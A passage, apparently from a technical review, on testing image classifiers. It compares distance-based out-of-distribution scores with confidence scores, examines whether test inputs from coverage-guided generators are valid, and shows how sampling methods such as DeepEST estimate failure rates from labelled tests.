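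The researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data and shrinks as more is added, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input and doesn't. Distance can only stand in for the epistemic kind. DuFP's mixture of ambiguity and atypicality is one response to this limit. Some theory also supports using more than one score. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that several formulations of when a classifier should decline to answer lead to the same class of optimal strategies, and contrasts these with methods that output a single uncertainty score.

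### Outside the distribution or outside the model's scope

Guérin and colleagues turn the four cases into definitions. Let f(x) be the network's answer to input x and Ω(x) the correct one. The network's scope is the set of inputs it gets right,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

and an input outside this set is out of model scope. An input is out of distribution if it lies outside D_ID, the domain that the training data came from.

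D_ID doesn't depend on the network, but the scope changes whenever developers retrain it. D_ID also has no clear edge. The network still gets four in five images right at the first brightening step, and it isn't obvious whether those images count as out of distribution. The scope's edge is clear once somebody supplies the correct answers, but the need for those answers is why developers rank tests.

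Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every ordinary one, to see how well it would catch a network's errors. They tested 54 scenarios, using two networks and combining CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with images of new classes, altered images and adversarial images. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario. With altered and adversarial images, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

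The 93% is probably too optimistic, because it depends on the mix of familiar and new-class images. Suppose a classifier is 93.7% accurate on familiar images and gets every new-class image wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, the detector misses only about 6% of all errors. If one image in a hundred is from a new class, it misses about 86%. Unfamiliar inputs are rare in many applications, so most errors there may be on inputs close to the training data.

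A larger benchmark compares real scores on more natural shifts. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, rank inputs by a confidence score, accept the most confident share, and record the error rate among the accepted inputs. They average this rate over all possible shares, so lower is better. The table compares the highest class probability with the Mahalanobis distance, the measure behind MDSA, both using vision transformers:

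| Test data | Highest probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, new kinds of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Wildlife photographs, new subgroups | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Tissue images, new subgroups | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| House numbers mixed with CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.3% | 4.9% |

The last row is the only one in which distance did better, and its unfamiliar images were unrelated to the task. Distance also did better on some closer new classes, such as digits held out from the house numbers, but did worse on every shift in which the correct class was still available. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise reports that better detection of unfamiliar inputs need not mean better detection of errors on familiar ones.

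These results are evidence against using distance as a general failure score, but not against using it when a tester is mainly worried about inputs completely unlike the training data.

### Features learned for another purpose

Distance may be unreliable even for foreign inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a feature-based score measures whether an input's features look unusual, not whether the input itself is unusual. A network has no reason to learn features its task doesn't need.

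A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was tested on dogs, their feature vectors almost completely overlapped those of the cats, since nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier mislabels every dog because it has no dog class, but ranking tests by distance would place the dogs almost at random.

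Larger networks learn richer features, which improves detection slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of a set of similar but new classes. The training used labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might reduce it somewhat.

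A second problem is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty and only add noise to the distance. Keeping just the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a tester would have to know beforehand what kind of novelty to expect.

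The paper criticizes output uncertainty just as strongly. Networks are often unsure about photographs that contain several objects, even though these are ordinary ImageNet images, and uncertainty scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This criticism matters less when the goal is to find failures, because an image that leaves the network unsure may be worth labelling whether or not it is out of distribution. A distance score, however, would rate a dog with a cat's features as safe even though the network misclassifies it.

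### Feature collapse and networks that preserve distance

The dogs are an example of feature collapse, in which an input far from the training data gets features typical of that data. Suppose inputs are two-dimensional, with one class around (−1, 0) and the other around (1, 0). The first coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart, so a network may learn the feature h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and ignore the second coordinate. An input at (1, 50) then gets the feature 1, the same as a typical member of the second class, so the distance between them in feature space is 0.

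One remedy is to train the network so that it can't discard distances. The requirement, known as a bi-Lipschitz condition, is that for any two inputs x and x′

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖,

with L₁ greater than 0. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes to the input from causing large jumps. The feature x₁ breaks the lower bound, because two inputs that differ only in x₂ have the same feature.

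Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) built this into a method called SNGP in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. SNGP limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a distance and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. It works with residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) explains that such a layer meets the condition if g multiplies distances by at most c, where c is less than 1. The layer then shrinks a distance to no less than 1 − c times its original size and stretches it to no more than 1 + c times.

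The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, a distance could shrink to a thousandth of its original size or grow 58-fold. Most methods allow c above 1 because this gives better results, but the guarantee then no longer holds. Layers that reduce an image's resolution can also cause collapse again.

Even so, such networks often recognise foreign inputs much better than unconstrained ones. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues tried to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. For one method, the AUROC was 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. But the two versions used different architectures, and only the constrained one had residual connections. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) later attributed most of the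 reduction in feature collapse to those connections. It also found that preserving features irrelevant to the task can reduce performance.

van Amersfoort and colleagues noticed a weakness in SNGP's approximation too. In a small example with 1,000 training points, its uncertainty was high in a region without data. With a million points it was low there, although the region was still empty.

None of this shows that preserving distance helps to find errors, and Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested exactly that. They measured how well each method's uncertainty separated wrong answers from correct ones. One test set consisted of simulated road scenes with falling light and increasing rain, in which the network labelled every pixel:

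| Method | Source of the uncertainty score | CIFAR-10, damaged images | Road scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | class probabilities | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | predictions of a distance-aware output layer | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | density of training features | 0.673 | 0.467 |

DDU, the density method of Mukhoti and colleagues, had distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers better than both the ordinary network and SNGP, with an AUROC of 97.9% against 94.4% and 94.0%. But on the road scenes it was worse than guessing at finding mistakes. Postels and colleagues suggest that feature vectors carry a lot of information unrelated to whether the answer is right, and they advise against relying on feature distance alone.

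*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) lets developers set the two bounds of such networks directly. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still lists SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network. SNGP's success is at best modest support for the distance school, because its score combines distance with the prediction.

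Before trusting a distance ranking, a developer can at least check for collapse. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes withholding a section of the training data, training on the rest, and verifying that the withheld inputs don't get the same features as the others. This check can miss collapse in kinds of input that weren't withheld, so withholding night scenes wouldn't reveal that snow scenes collapse.

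### The case for testing far inputs anyway

Engineers routinely run tests they expect a system to pass. A test on an unlit motorway, where a mistake could kill someone, can be worth more than several tests that reveal harmless confusions between cats and dogs, even if the system nearly always passes the motorway tests. On this view, the failure counts in the previous section are the wrong measure of a test's value.

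That is a good reason to test a hazard that somebody has identified, but distance alone doesn't identify one. The unlit motorway matters because of what could happen there, and it would matter just as much if the training data were full of motorways at night. Cheng and colleagues add that a monitor gives no warning for inputs that fall in the corners of its boxes. It also gives no warning when the network is wrong about an input close to the training data, since it is designed to accept familiar-looking inputs.

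Another defence is that a confident answer where there are no data is a defect even if it is right. Liu and colleagues formalise this in the SNGP paper. They show that if nothing is known about the correct answers far from the data, giving every class the same probability minimises the worst possible loss. With ten classes and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, equal probabilities always give a loss of 0.9. A fully confident answer gives a loss of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong.

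This supports the concern behind the corner experiment more than it supports ranking tests by distance. A tester can see that a network is confident by running it, without labelling the input, so checks for unjustified confidence needn't use the labelling budget.

The worst-case reasoning also leads to more caution than most users want. CLIP is useful partly because it recognises many sketches unlike anything in its training data, and assigning every class equal probability would discard those answers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) mentions a definition that allows for such generalization, under which the inputs to detect are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

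Training a network to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs can also reduce its accuracy. In the 2025 critique, Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to assign equal probabilities to all classes on a large set of unrelated images. The classifier became better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of the old classes fell by more than 10%. The repair of the corners has the same aim, but Cheng and colleagues reported its accuracy only on ordinary digits, so their results don't show whether it reduces accuracy on altered ones.

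### Failure rates by distance

The dispute is partly about facts that nobody has measured well. A useful study would collect images taken under naturally different conditions, such as at another hospital or in another winter, and compute their distances from the training data in the features of the network under test. It would divide the images into, say, ten bands by distance, label 200 random images from each, and report the failure rate and estimated number of failures in every band. With 200 labels, a failure rate of 20% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a steep rise in failures with distance.

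The most informative comparison would be between inputs that get the same class probabilities but lie at different distances from the training data. If the far inputs fail much more often than the near ones, distance carries information that uncertainty lacks, and testers should use it on confident answers in particular. If they fail equally often, a tester who already ranks by uncertainty finds no extra failures by measuring distance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues came close to this comparison with their sketches, but they measured similarity with a different network and didn't account for CLIP's own confidence.

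## Whether the proposed tests can occur in use

Images from another hospital or another winter have one clear advantage as tests because someone took them in real conditions. Many of the tests the two schools propose did not come from a camera. The corner method produces feature vectors, and coverage-guided programs alter images until more neurons become active. A failure on such a test matters much less if no similar input can ever reach the network.

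It helps to keep three properties apart. A feature vector is reachable if some input makes the network produce it. An input is valid if a person would accept it as belonging to the task. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, make this more precise by requiring that a human expert can confidently give the input one of the task's labels. An input is likely if it turns up often in operation. For a network that reads road signs, the combinations look like this:

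| Proposed test | Reachable | Valid | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| activations that no image can produce | no | – | – |
| random static | yes | no | no |
| a frame from a camera with mud on the lens | yes | no | yes |
| a stop sign painted blue | yes | yes | no |
| an ordinary stop sign | yes | yes | yes |

Camera lenses on cars do get muddy in use. No label is correct for the resulting image, but the system should respond with a warning. A tester who discards every invalid input never checks for that warning.

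### Corners that no image may reach

Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, and the sum going into the second is always the negative of the sum going into the first. If these sums range from −1 to 1 on the training data, both activations range from 0 to 1, and the monitor's box is a square. No input can activate both neurons at once, so the top right corner is unreachable. If the training data fill the range, it is also the only unsupported corner. With φ = 3, it lies at least three steps from every training vector, because at least one neuron is at 0 in each. The corner algorithm would therefore direct the tester to this unreachable corner, and DeepCT likewise counts "both on" as a target for this pair.

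The activations of real neurons are often correlated, though rarely exact opposites. Nobody knows how many of the trillion corners in a 40-neuron box are reachable. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of turning corners into images.

If each neuron's highest and lowest activations depended on separate parts of the image, a tester could assemble an image for any corner from those parts. To look for such parts, Cheng and colleagues took the five images with a neuron's highest activations and the five with its lowest, then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an activation back to the pixels that contributed to it. The parts overlapped, so neurons could not be cleanly matched with pieces of image. On a 20 km/h speed limit sign, the area behind the highest activations covered much of the area behind the lowest.

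The other attempt used optimisation. Starting from a training image x with correct label y, a program changes the pixels step by step to reduce

loss = −λ · cross-entropy(network's output for x, y) + ‖fˡ(x) − p‖,

where p is a point in the chosen corner. The cross-entropy grows as the network gives the correct class less probability, so the first term pushes the network towards a wrong answer. The second term pulls the feature vector towards the corner, and λ balances the two. This worked for some corners, including the one where a 1 became a 4. It was hard when δ was small, perhaps because narrow strips make a tiny target: with 40 neurons, halving δ divides a corner's volume by about a trillion.

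A failed search doesn't show that a corner is unreachable, because a longer search might succeed. Cheng and colleagues note that only formal verification could answer the question, which here means proving, one corner at a time, that no combination of pixel values puts the feature vector in that corner.

A successful search can show that a corner is reachable, but not that a valid image reaches it, because the loss has no term that keeps the picture recognisable. The loss also directly rewards wrong answers, and similar searches make networks fail close to the training data too, so the misread 1 is weak evidence that corners are dangerous. A fairer test would set λ to 0, search only for the corner, and then check the network's answer.

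The review *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a method by Toledo and colleagues that uses a model of the environment to confine verification to meaningful regions of the input space. This method might establish whether any realistic image reaches a corner, but the result would be only as reliable as the model's criteria for realism.

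Cheng and colleagues treat the difficulty of making images as another reason to retrain the last layers, which requires no images. But if no input can reach a corner, retraining there fixes nothing that a user will see, and it could still have side effects on ordinary inputs. They also suggest, as future work, ranking corners by estimated probability instead of Hamming distance. This would favour corners that inputs might reach, but probably also corners near the training data, which the present method removes first.

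### What coverage-guided programs produce

Coverage-guided programs start from real images, so their tests are reachable, but they can be invalid. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined three programs that generate tests to raise neuron coverage, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on four networks for MNIST digits and four for SVHN house numbers. They trained a variational autoencoder on each network's training images. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well and strange ones badly, so they counted a test as invalid if its score for how well it could be rebuilt fell below a threshold. For MNIST, they chose the threshold that best separated digits from pictures of clothing, and for SVHN, the one that best separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

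By this measure, 42% of the tests were invalid on average, and all of DeepConcolic's were. On the MNIST networks, DeepXplore's tests were invalid more than 90% of the time when it covered part of the image with a patch, but less than 1% of the time when it altered small squares.

Coverage did little to separate the two groups. On one small digit classifier, DeepXplore's first 100 valid tests activated 69.2% of the neurons and its first 100 invalid tests 67.3%. Together they reached 80.8%, so a tester who aims for coverage has a reason to keep the invalid ones. (Some of that rise would come from adding any hundred new images.)

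However, the 42% depends on the autoencoder. PixelCNN++, another generative model that Dola and colleagues tried, rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST tests, whereas the autoencoder rejected at most 46% for any of the four networks.

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 crowd workers to judge images from five generators, with two workers per image. Each worker either picked a class or said that the image didn't belong to the task. The table compares their judgments with the output of a filter like the one Dola and colleagues used. The human figures exclude images on which the two workers disagreed. Sinvad alters the numbers from which a generative model produces an image, and DeepJanus bends the curves of a vector drawing of a digit.

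| Generator and dataset | Valid according to people | Valid according to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, MNIST | 81% | 35% |
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 100% | 37% |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 61% | 0% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 60% | 100% |

The filter did worse on DeepXplore's digits than the first row suggests. It accepted all 18 that people rejected and rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted. MNIST digits have a black background, and a little grey there can make an image too different from the training images for the autoencoder, even though the digit is still easy to read. On ImageNet, the filter instead accepted images it should have rejected, because its training photographs were so varied that it could rebuild almost anything, including meaningless patchworks of familiar textures. Over all the datasets, the two automated filters in the study agreed with people 78% of the time.

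This makes the 42% look too high, at least for MNIST. But the human study was narrow, because every test started from an image of a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza, and each generator supplied only 20 ImageNet images.

The same study also found that generators often change an image's correct label, although they assume that a small alteration leaves it unchanged. This problem may be more serious. On SVHN, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average, and only 9% of Sinvad's did. People saw one of Sinvad's altered 5s as a 1. If the network also classifies it as a 1, the program records a failure although the classification is correct.

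These results do not show that seeking coverage itself makes images unnatural. DLFuzz seeks neuron coverage, yet people accepted at least 96% of its images on every dataset, probably because it changes pixels only slightly. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, come closer to isolating the effect of coverage. They used coverage-seeking versions of two standard attacks to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, varying the weight on coverage. For photographs and road scenes, they compared coverage with two automatic scores of how natural the images looked. Higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 comparisons, and only one comparison showed a strong link between higher coverage and more natural images. However, for the attack that strictly limits the change to each pixel, more than half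 of the results were not statistically significant. The size of the change therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the attack seeks coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also looked at driving images from DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest. Many had turned completely white but were still labeled with their original steering angle as the correct answer.

The coverage criterion used to generate tests also affects how many of them resemble the training data. Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, generated tests under two criteria and removed those that an out-of-distribution detector scored as stranger than 99% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 the detector removed 55.44% of the failures found under neuron coverage, but only 9.76% of those found under k-multisection coverage. A likely reason is that k-multisection coverage gives no credit for activations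 outside the training range. Under neuron coverage the detector also removed 61.81% of the tests that the network had answered correctly, so it was not simply picking out misclassified tests.

### Filters and what they throw away

The usual remedy is to build a validity filter into the generator. Dola and colleagues added λ times the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, to steer the search towards images the autoencoder could rebuild. From the same 200 starting images, the modified version produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as the original on the MNIST networks and 1.6 times as many on the SVHN networks. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But the same autoencoder both guided the search and determined which tests counted as valid, and the human study shows how much such judgements can differ from a person's.

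Filtering seems to help with retraining. In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) ran 451 experiments with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs, and found that retraining that took the data distribution into account did up to 21.5% better than retraining that didn't. In the smaller 2021 study, retraining on 10,000 failures that passed the filter gave 10.05% higher accuracy than retraining on unfiltered ones. Retraining only on failures outside the distribution lowered accuracy by 54.62% on average. Berend measured accuracy on 2,000 other generated failures, so these figures don't show how the networks would do on inputs from actual use.

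A filter that keeps only typical inputs mainly harms distance rankings, because it removes the inputs far from the training data that they would put first. Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *DistXplore*, object that earlier work treats "out of distribution" as if it meant "invalid". A customer can write a digit on a cheque in handwriting unlike any in the training data. They show altered images of digits, house numbers and clothes that remain recognisable although an autoencoder filter rejects them.

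In some generators the trade-off is explicit. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, study a setting called truncation. The generator draws an image from a list of numbers w, and truncation moves w towards the average list w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ = 0.6 moves each image's starting point to 60% of its original distance from the average. On MNIST, this raised the share of tests that people accepted from 44% to 80%, but reduced the average visual difference between accepted tests from 0.194 to 0.152. At ψ = 0.5, the share accepted fell back to 68%. Each share is based on only 25 images.

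Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each image, only as far as necessary, which reduced the loss of variety. The average difference rose to 0.252, and people accepted 60% of the tests. With this method, they needed 161 starting points to get 15 valid failures, compared with 504 to get 11 without truncation. The method brought no such gain on CIFAR-10.

Whether a filter is defensible also depends on whether the finished system filters its inputs. Dola and colleagues sketch a design in which an out-of-distribution detector screens inputs before they reach the network and returns an error for those it rejects. With that design, testers can reasonably leave rejected images out of the network's tests, as long as they test the detector on a wider range. If the filter is used only during testing, the network may still receive such images on the road and will produce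 outputs for them without any warning.

The design also means that the important failures are those the detector misses, which is the reason for testing corner cases. Wang and colleagues do this with a program that alters a group of images from one class until the group's outputs inside the network resemble those of another class. One defence caught 66% of the resulting failures, compared with almost 100% of those from ordinary attacks and from generators that stay close to the training distribution. They check validity only by limiting how far an image may differ from its original, so a person still has to look at the images to judge whether they are valid.

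Another option is to keep doubtful tests and mark them. *TestifAI* (2026) combines several alterations of an image and reports a quality estimate beside each result, leaving the user to decide which severe cases fall within acceptable conditions. It doesn't apply a fixed cut-off, which is reasonable because people could identify some images but not others with the same realism score. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) has people judge separately whether an image keeps its label, looks realistic and is ambiguous. These judgements give the tester more information, but they require some of the human effort that ranking is meant to save.

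For named conditions, the experts' rules against impossible scenes already exclude some of the tests a filter would remove, but nobody can write such rules for neurons. The rules also don't show how common a possible scene is. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) points out that filters have the same limit, since they flag outliers but ignore how likely the remaining inputs are. A scene that barely passes the filter counts the same as one that cars encounter every minute.

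Recorded data avoid most of these problems. If a tester ranks unlabelled frames from a fleet of cars, every frame has occurred in use at least once, whether the ranking uses coverage or distance. Some frames will be invalid, such as one taken with mud on the lens, but the system still has to handle them. Distance ranking is also most useful here, because it can pick out the unusual frames from millions of ordinary ones without discarding any.

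Recordings often miss rare events. If something happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, a fleet that records 1,000 hours has only about a 10% chance of capturing it. To test for it sooner, a team has to stage or generate the scene, then have someone check that the picture shows what it should.

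## What each kind of testing says about dependability

Besides ranking tests, a tester can use frames drawn at random from a fleet of cars' recordings to estimate how often the network fails on the road. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes this aim from finding many failures. In debug testing, the tester searches for failures so that developers can remove their causes. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs as often as they occur in use and waits for failures to occur, to measure the program's reliability.

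Operational testing depends on the operational profile, which gives every input t a probability Q(t) of coming next. If F is the set of inputs on which the network fails, the probability of failure on the next input is

θ = sum of Q(t) over all t in F,

and the probability of getting N independent inputs right is

R(N) = (1 − θ)ᴺ.

A network with θ = 0.1% has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 independent inputs right. (Successive camera frames are not independent, so a car maker would have to count separate scenes or trips.)

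Ranking tests by coverage, distance or output uncertainty is a form of debug testing. Frankl and colleagues write that if testers choose inputs in any way other than by the operational profile, the chance of hitting a failure in testing has "no necessary relation" to the chance of failure in use.

### More failures found, less reliability gained

Frankl and colleagues compare the two kinds of testing by the failure probability that remains after developers have fixed whatever the tests exposed. They call a set of failing inputs that one fix removes a failure region. Let q be the probability that an input in use falls in the region and d the probability that a debug test does. After T tests, the expected remaining failure probability is

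q(1 − d)ᵀ for debug testing, and q(1 − q)ᵀ for operational testing.

With a single failure region, debug testing does better whenever d is greater than q. Suppose a network misreads snow-covered signs, which make up 0.1% of inputs in use (q) but 2% of the inputs that a ranking selects (d). After 200 tests, the chance of having missed the problem is about 2% with the ranking and 82% with operational testing.

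When a network has several failure regions, the method that finds more failures can leave the network less reliable than the other method would. Suppose the network also fails on two other kinds of input. Dim signs at night make up 1% of inputs in use, and stop signs painted blue make up 0.001%. A ranking that favours strange images selects dim signs 0.1% of the time and blue ones 20% of the time. In 100 tests it finds about 20 failures, nearly all of them blue signs, while operational testing finds about one. But once developers have fixed what each method found, the expected failure probability from these two causes is 0.90% after the ranking and 0.37% after operational testing.

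The model assumes that a fix removes the whole region and adds no new failures. Frankl and colleagues consider this unrealistic even for ordinary programs, and it is less realistic for networks, because retraining changes the weights that process every input. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, retraining on one kind of failure tended to make another kind worse. A tester therefore has to measure the retrained network again.

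The case for debug testing is strongest when failures are already very rare. Operational testing then hardly ever finds one, so only a deliberate search is likely to improve the network. But as Frankl and colleagues point out, such a search can't show that the network is as reliable as required.

### Estimating a failure rate from ranked tests

A tester can get both kinds of result from one labelling budget by adding a random sample. Suppose a team has 10,000 inputs drawn from use. It ranks them, labels the top 500 and finds 100 failures. It then labels a random 500 of the remaining 9,500 and finds 5. The failure rate in the lower part of the ranking is about 1%, so the estimate for the whole set is

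(100 + 9,500 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 1.95%.

The ranked tests alone have a failure rate of 20%, and pooling all 1,000 labels gives 10.5%. Both figures are far too high as estimates of the overall failure rate, because the team labelled every input at the top of the ranking but only about one in 19 of the others. Without the random sample, the team would know only that the overall rate is at least 1%.

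The estimate is uncertain because it relies on five failures in the random sample. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.2%. Labelling 1,000 inputs at random would have given almost the same standard error, about 0.4 percentage points, but would have found about 20 failures instead of 105.

The team could also have split its budget to get the most precise estimate. Survey statisticians assign more labels to a group that is larger or has more varied outcomes. By that rule, the team would have labeled about 175 of the top 500 and 825 of the rest. The standard error would have fallen to about 0.34 points, but the team would have found only about 43 failures.

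The same bias appears outside image classification. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) reports that, in experiments with sound recordings, uncorrected accuracy depended strongly on how the labelled subset was chosen.

### Sampling methods that do both

DeepEST mixes the search and the random sample into one procedure. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, start with one random input. For each later draw, the program picks at random with a probability of 0.2. Otherwise it favours inputs with a suspicious score, such as low confidence or high surprise. It records the probability q with which it drew each input and uses it to correct the estimate:

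estimated failure rate = (failures found earlier + y/q) / N,

where y is 1 if the new input fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose N is 10,000, earlier draws found 10 failures, and the program drew the next input with q = 0.001. The estimate is 10.1% if that input fails and 0.1% if it doesn't. Each single estimate is very rough, but each remaining failure adds 1/q with probability q, which averages out to exactly one failure. The program takes the mean over all draws.

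Guerriero and colleagues tested four versions on five image classifiers, with 200 labels each. The version guided by confidence found between 2 and 24 times as many failures as random sampling. On one CIFAR-10 network, it found 85 failures, compared with 12.6 for random sampling. However, its accuracy estimates were less precise than random sampling's on all five networks, and its mean squared error on that CIFAR-10 network was seven times as large. The version that combined confidence with the surprise score DSA found fewer failures, though still 2 to 9 times as many as random sampling, but its estimates were more precise on three of the five networks.

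Small random samples can miss failures and overestimate accuracy. For a digit classifier with 99.05% accuracy, 18 of 30 samples contained no failures, so each of those 18 gave an estimated accuracy of 100%.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods, including DeepEST. The table gives the average number of failures found with 200 labels when confidence guided the sampling (simple random sampling uses no score):

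| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Random sampling within groups of similar confidence | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Sampling in proportion to doubt | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

DeepEST gave worse accuracy estimates than most of the other methods. Sampling in proportion to doubt was a good compromise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where its estimates were about as accurate as those from random sampling, but its estimates on CIFAR-100 were significantly worse. Distance was again a weaker guide to failures than confidence, since this sampling found only 25.4 failures on MNIST when it used the surprise score LSA instead of confidence.

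Confident mistakes are the main danger for all such corrections. With 200 draws from 10,000 inputs, a failure with an average chance of selection adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, while one that was 100 times less likely to be drawn adds 50. Guerriero and colleagues saw such jumps in one of the eight methods whenever it drew a failure that the score had marked as safe. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but a tester has only one, so their estimate can be far off.

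The newest comparison concerns language models that classify program code. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tried 13 sampling methods on 17 models, with three tasks: recognising code that does the same thing, finding vulnerabilities, and finding code that its own developers have marked as needing repair (technical debt). The table shows typical errors in the accuracy estimate, in percentage points, and failures found with 200 labels, again guided by confidence:

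| Method | Matching code: error | Matching code: failures | Technical debt: error | Technical debt: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 40.6 | 3.4 | 79.8 |
| K-centre grouping | 1.9 | 41.7 | 2.8 | 80.2 |
| Sampling in proportion to doubt | 2.6 | 44.5 | 3.2 | 88.8 |
| RHC sampling | 9.1 | 83.4 | 11.7 | 101.9 |

K-centre grouping extends the worked example to more groups. It arranges the inputs by score, picks centres that are far apart, assigns each input to its nearest centre, and samples at random within each group. On technical debt, simple random sampling would need roughly 300 labels to match the error that K-centre grouping reaches with 200. But K-centre grouping finds hardly more failures than random sampling. RHC sampling, which splits the inputs into random groups and draws a suspicious input from each, finds far more failures but gives poor estimates.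 DeepSample reported good estimates for RHC sampling on most image classifiers, so the accuracy of its estimates may depend heavily on the task or the program.

Asgari and colleagues found that, across all methods, the distance scores LSA and MDSA led to better estimates than confidence did. Distance may therefore be more useful for dividing a test set into groups than for deciding which inputs to label first. With k-centre grouping, though, the choice of score made little difference.

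### When the conditions of use change

A dependability estimate from one operational profile may be wrong for another. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point about chatbots, whose users ask for very different things, but it applies equally to a road-sign classifier used in a different city.

If testers know which conditions matter, they can reweight old results instead of starting again. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, divide the possible conditions into regions and calculate

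failure rate in use = Σ (share of use in region r) × (failure rate of the tests in region r).

Suppose a network fails on 0.5% of dry scenes and 4% of rainy ones. It then fails on 0.85% of all scenes in a city where 10% are rainy, and on 1.9% in a city where 40% are.

The calculation needs at least one test in every region, so measuring coverage of named conditions helps in estimating reliability. If 2% of scenes in the second city are snowy and nobody has tested snow, the true failure rate could be up to two percentage points higher than the rate estimated from the tested scenes. A coverage report would show that snow is untested. But one test per region is far too few to estimate that region's failure rate, because the result can only be 0% or 100%.

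O'Brien and colleagues also separate harmful failures from harmless ones. They ran 100,000 simulations of a robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. The robot succeeded in 90.35% of runs, missed the goal without a collision in 4.18% and collided in 5.47%. Every collision happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. These results therefore predict no collisions if all goals are within 30 inches, and collisions in about 13.7% of runs if the goals are spread evenly between 30 and 50 inches and nothing else changes. The researchers report accurate predictions for four new sets of conditions.

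The method is harder to apply to road images because it assumes that testers know every variable that affects the outcome. Two rainy photographs can differ in thousands of ways that no list of conditions captures, and the network may fail on only one of them. Records from the road can also lack the details needed for reweighting. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) argues that assessors who use such records should include the resulting uncertainty in any reliability claim.

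### When to stop testing

With coverage, testers can simply stop once the tests have reached an agreed share of the targets. Distance scores have no natural end point, although a tester could label every input beyond a chosen distance. Neither stopping rule depends on how many failures the tests reveal.

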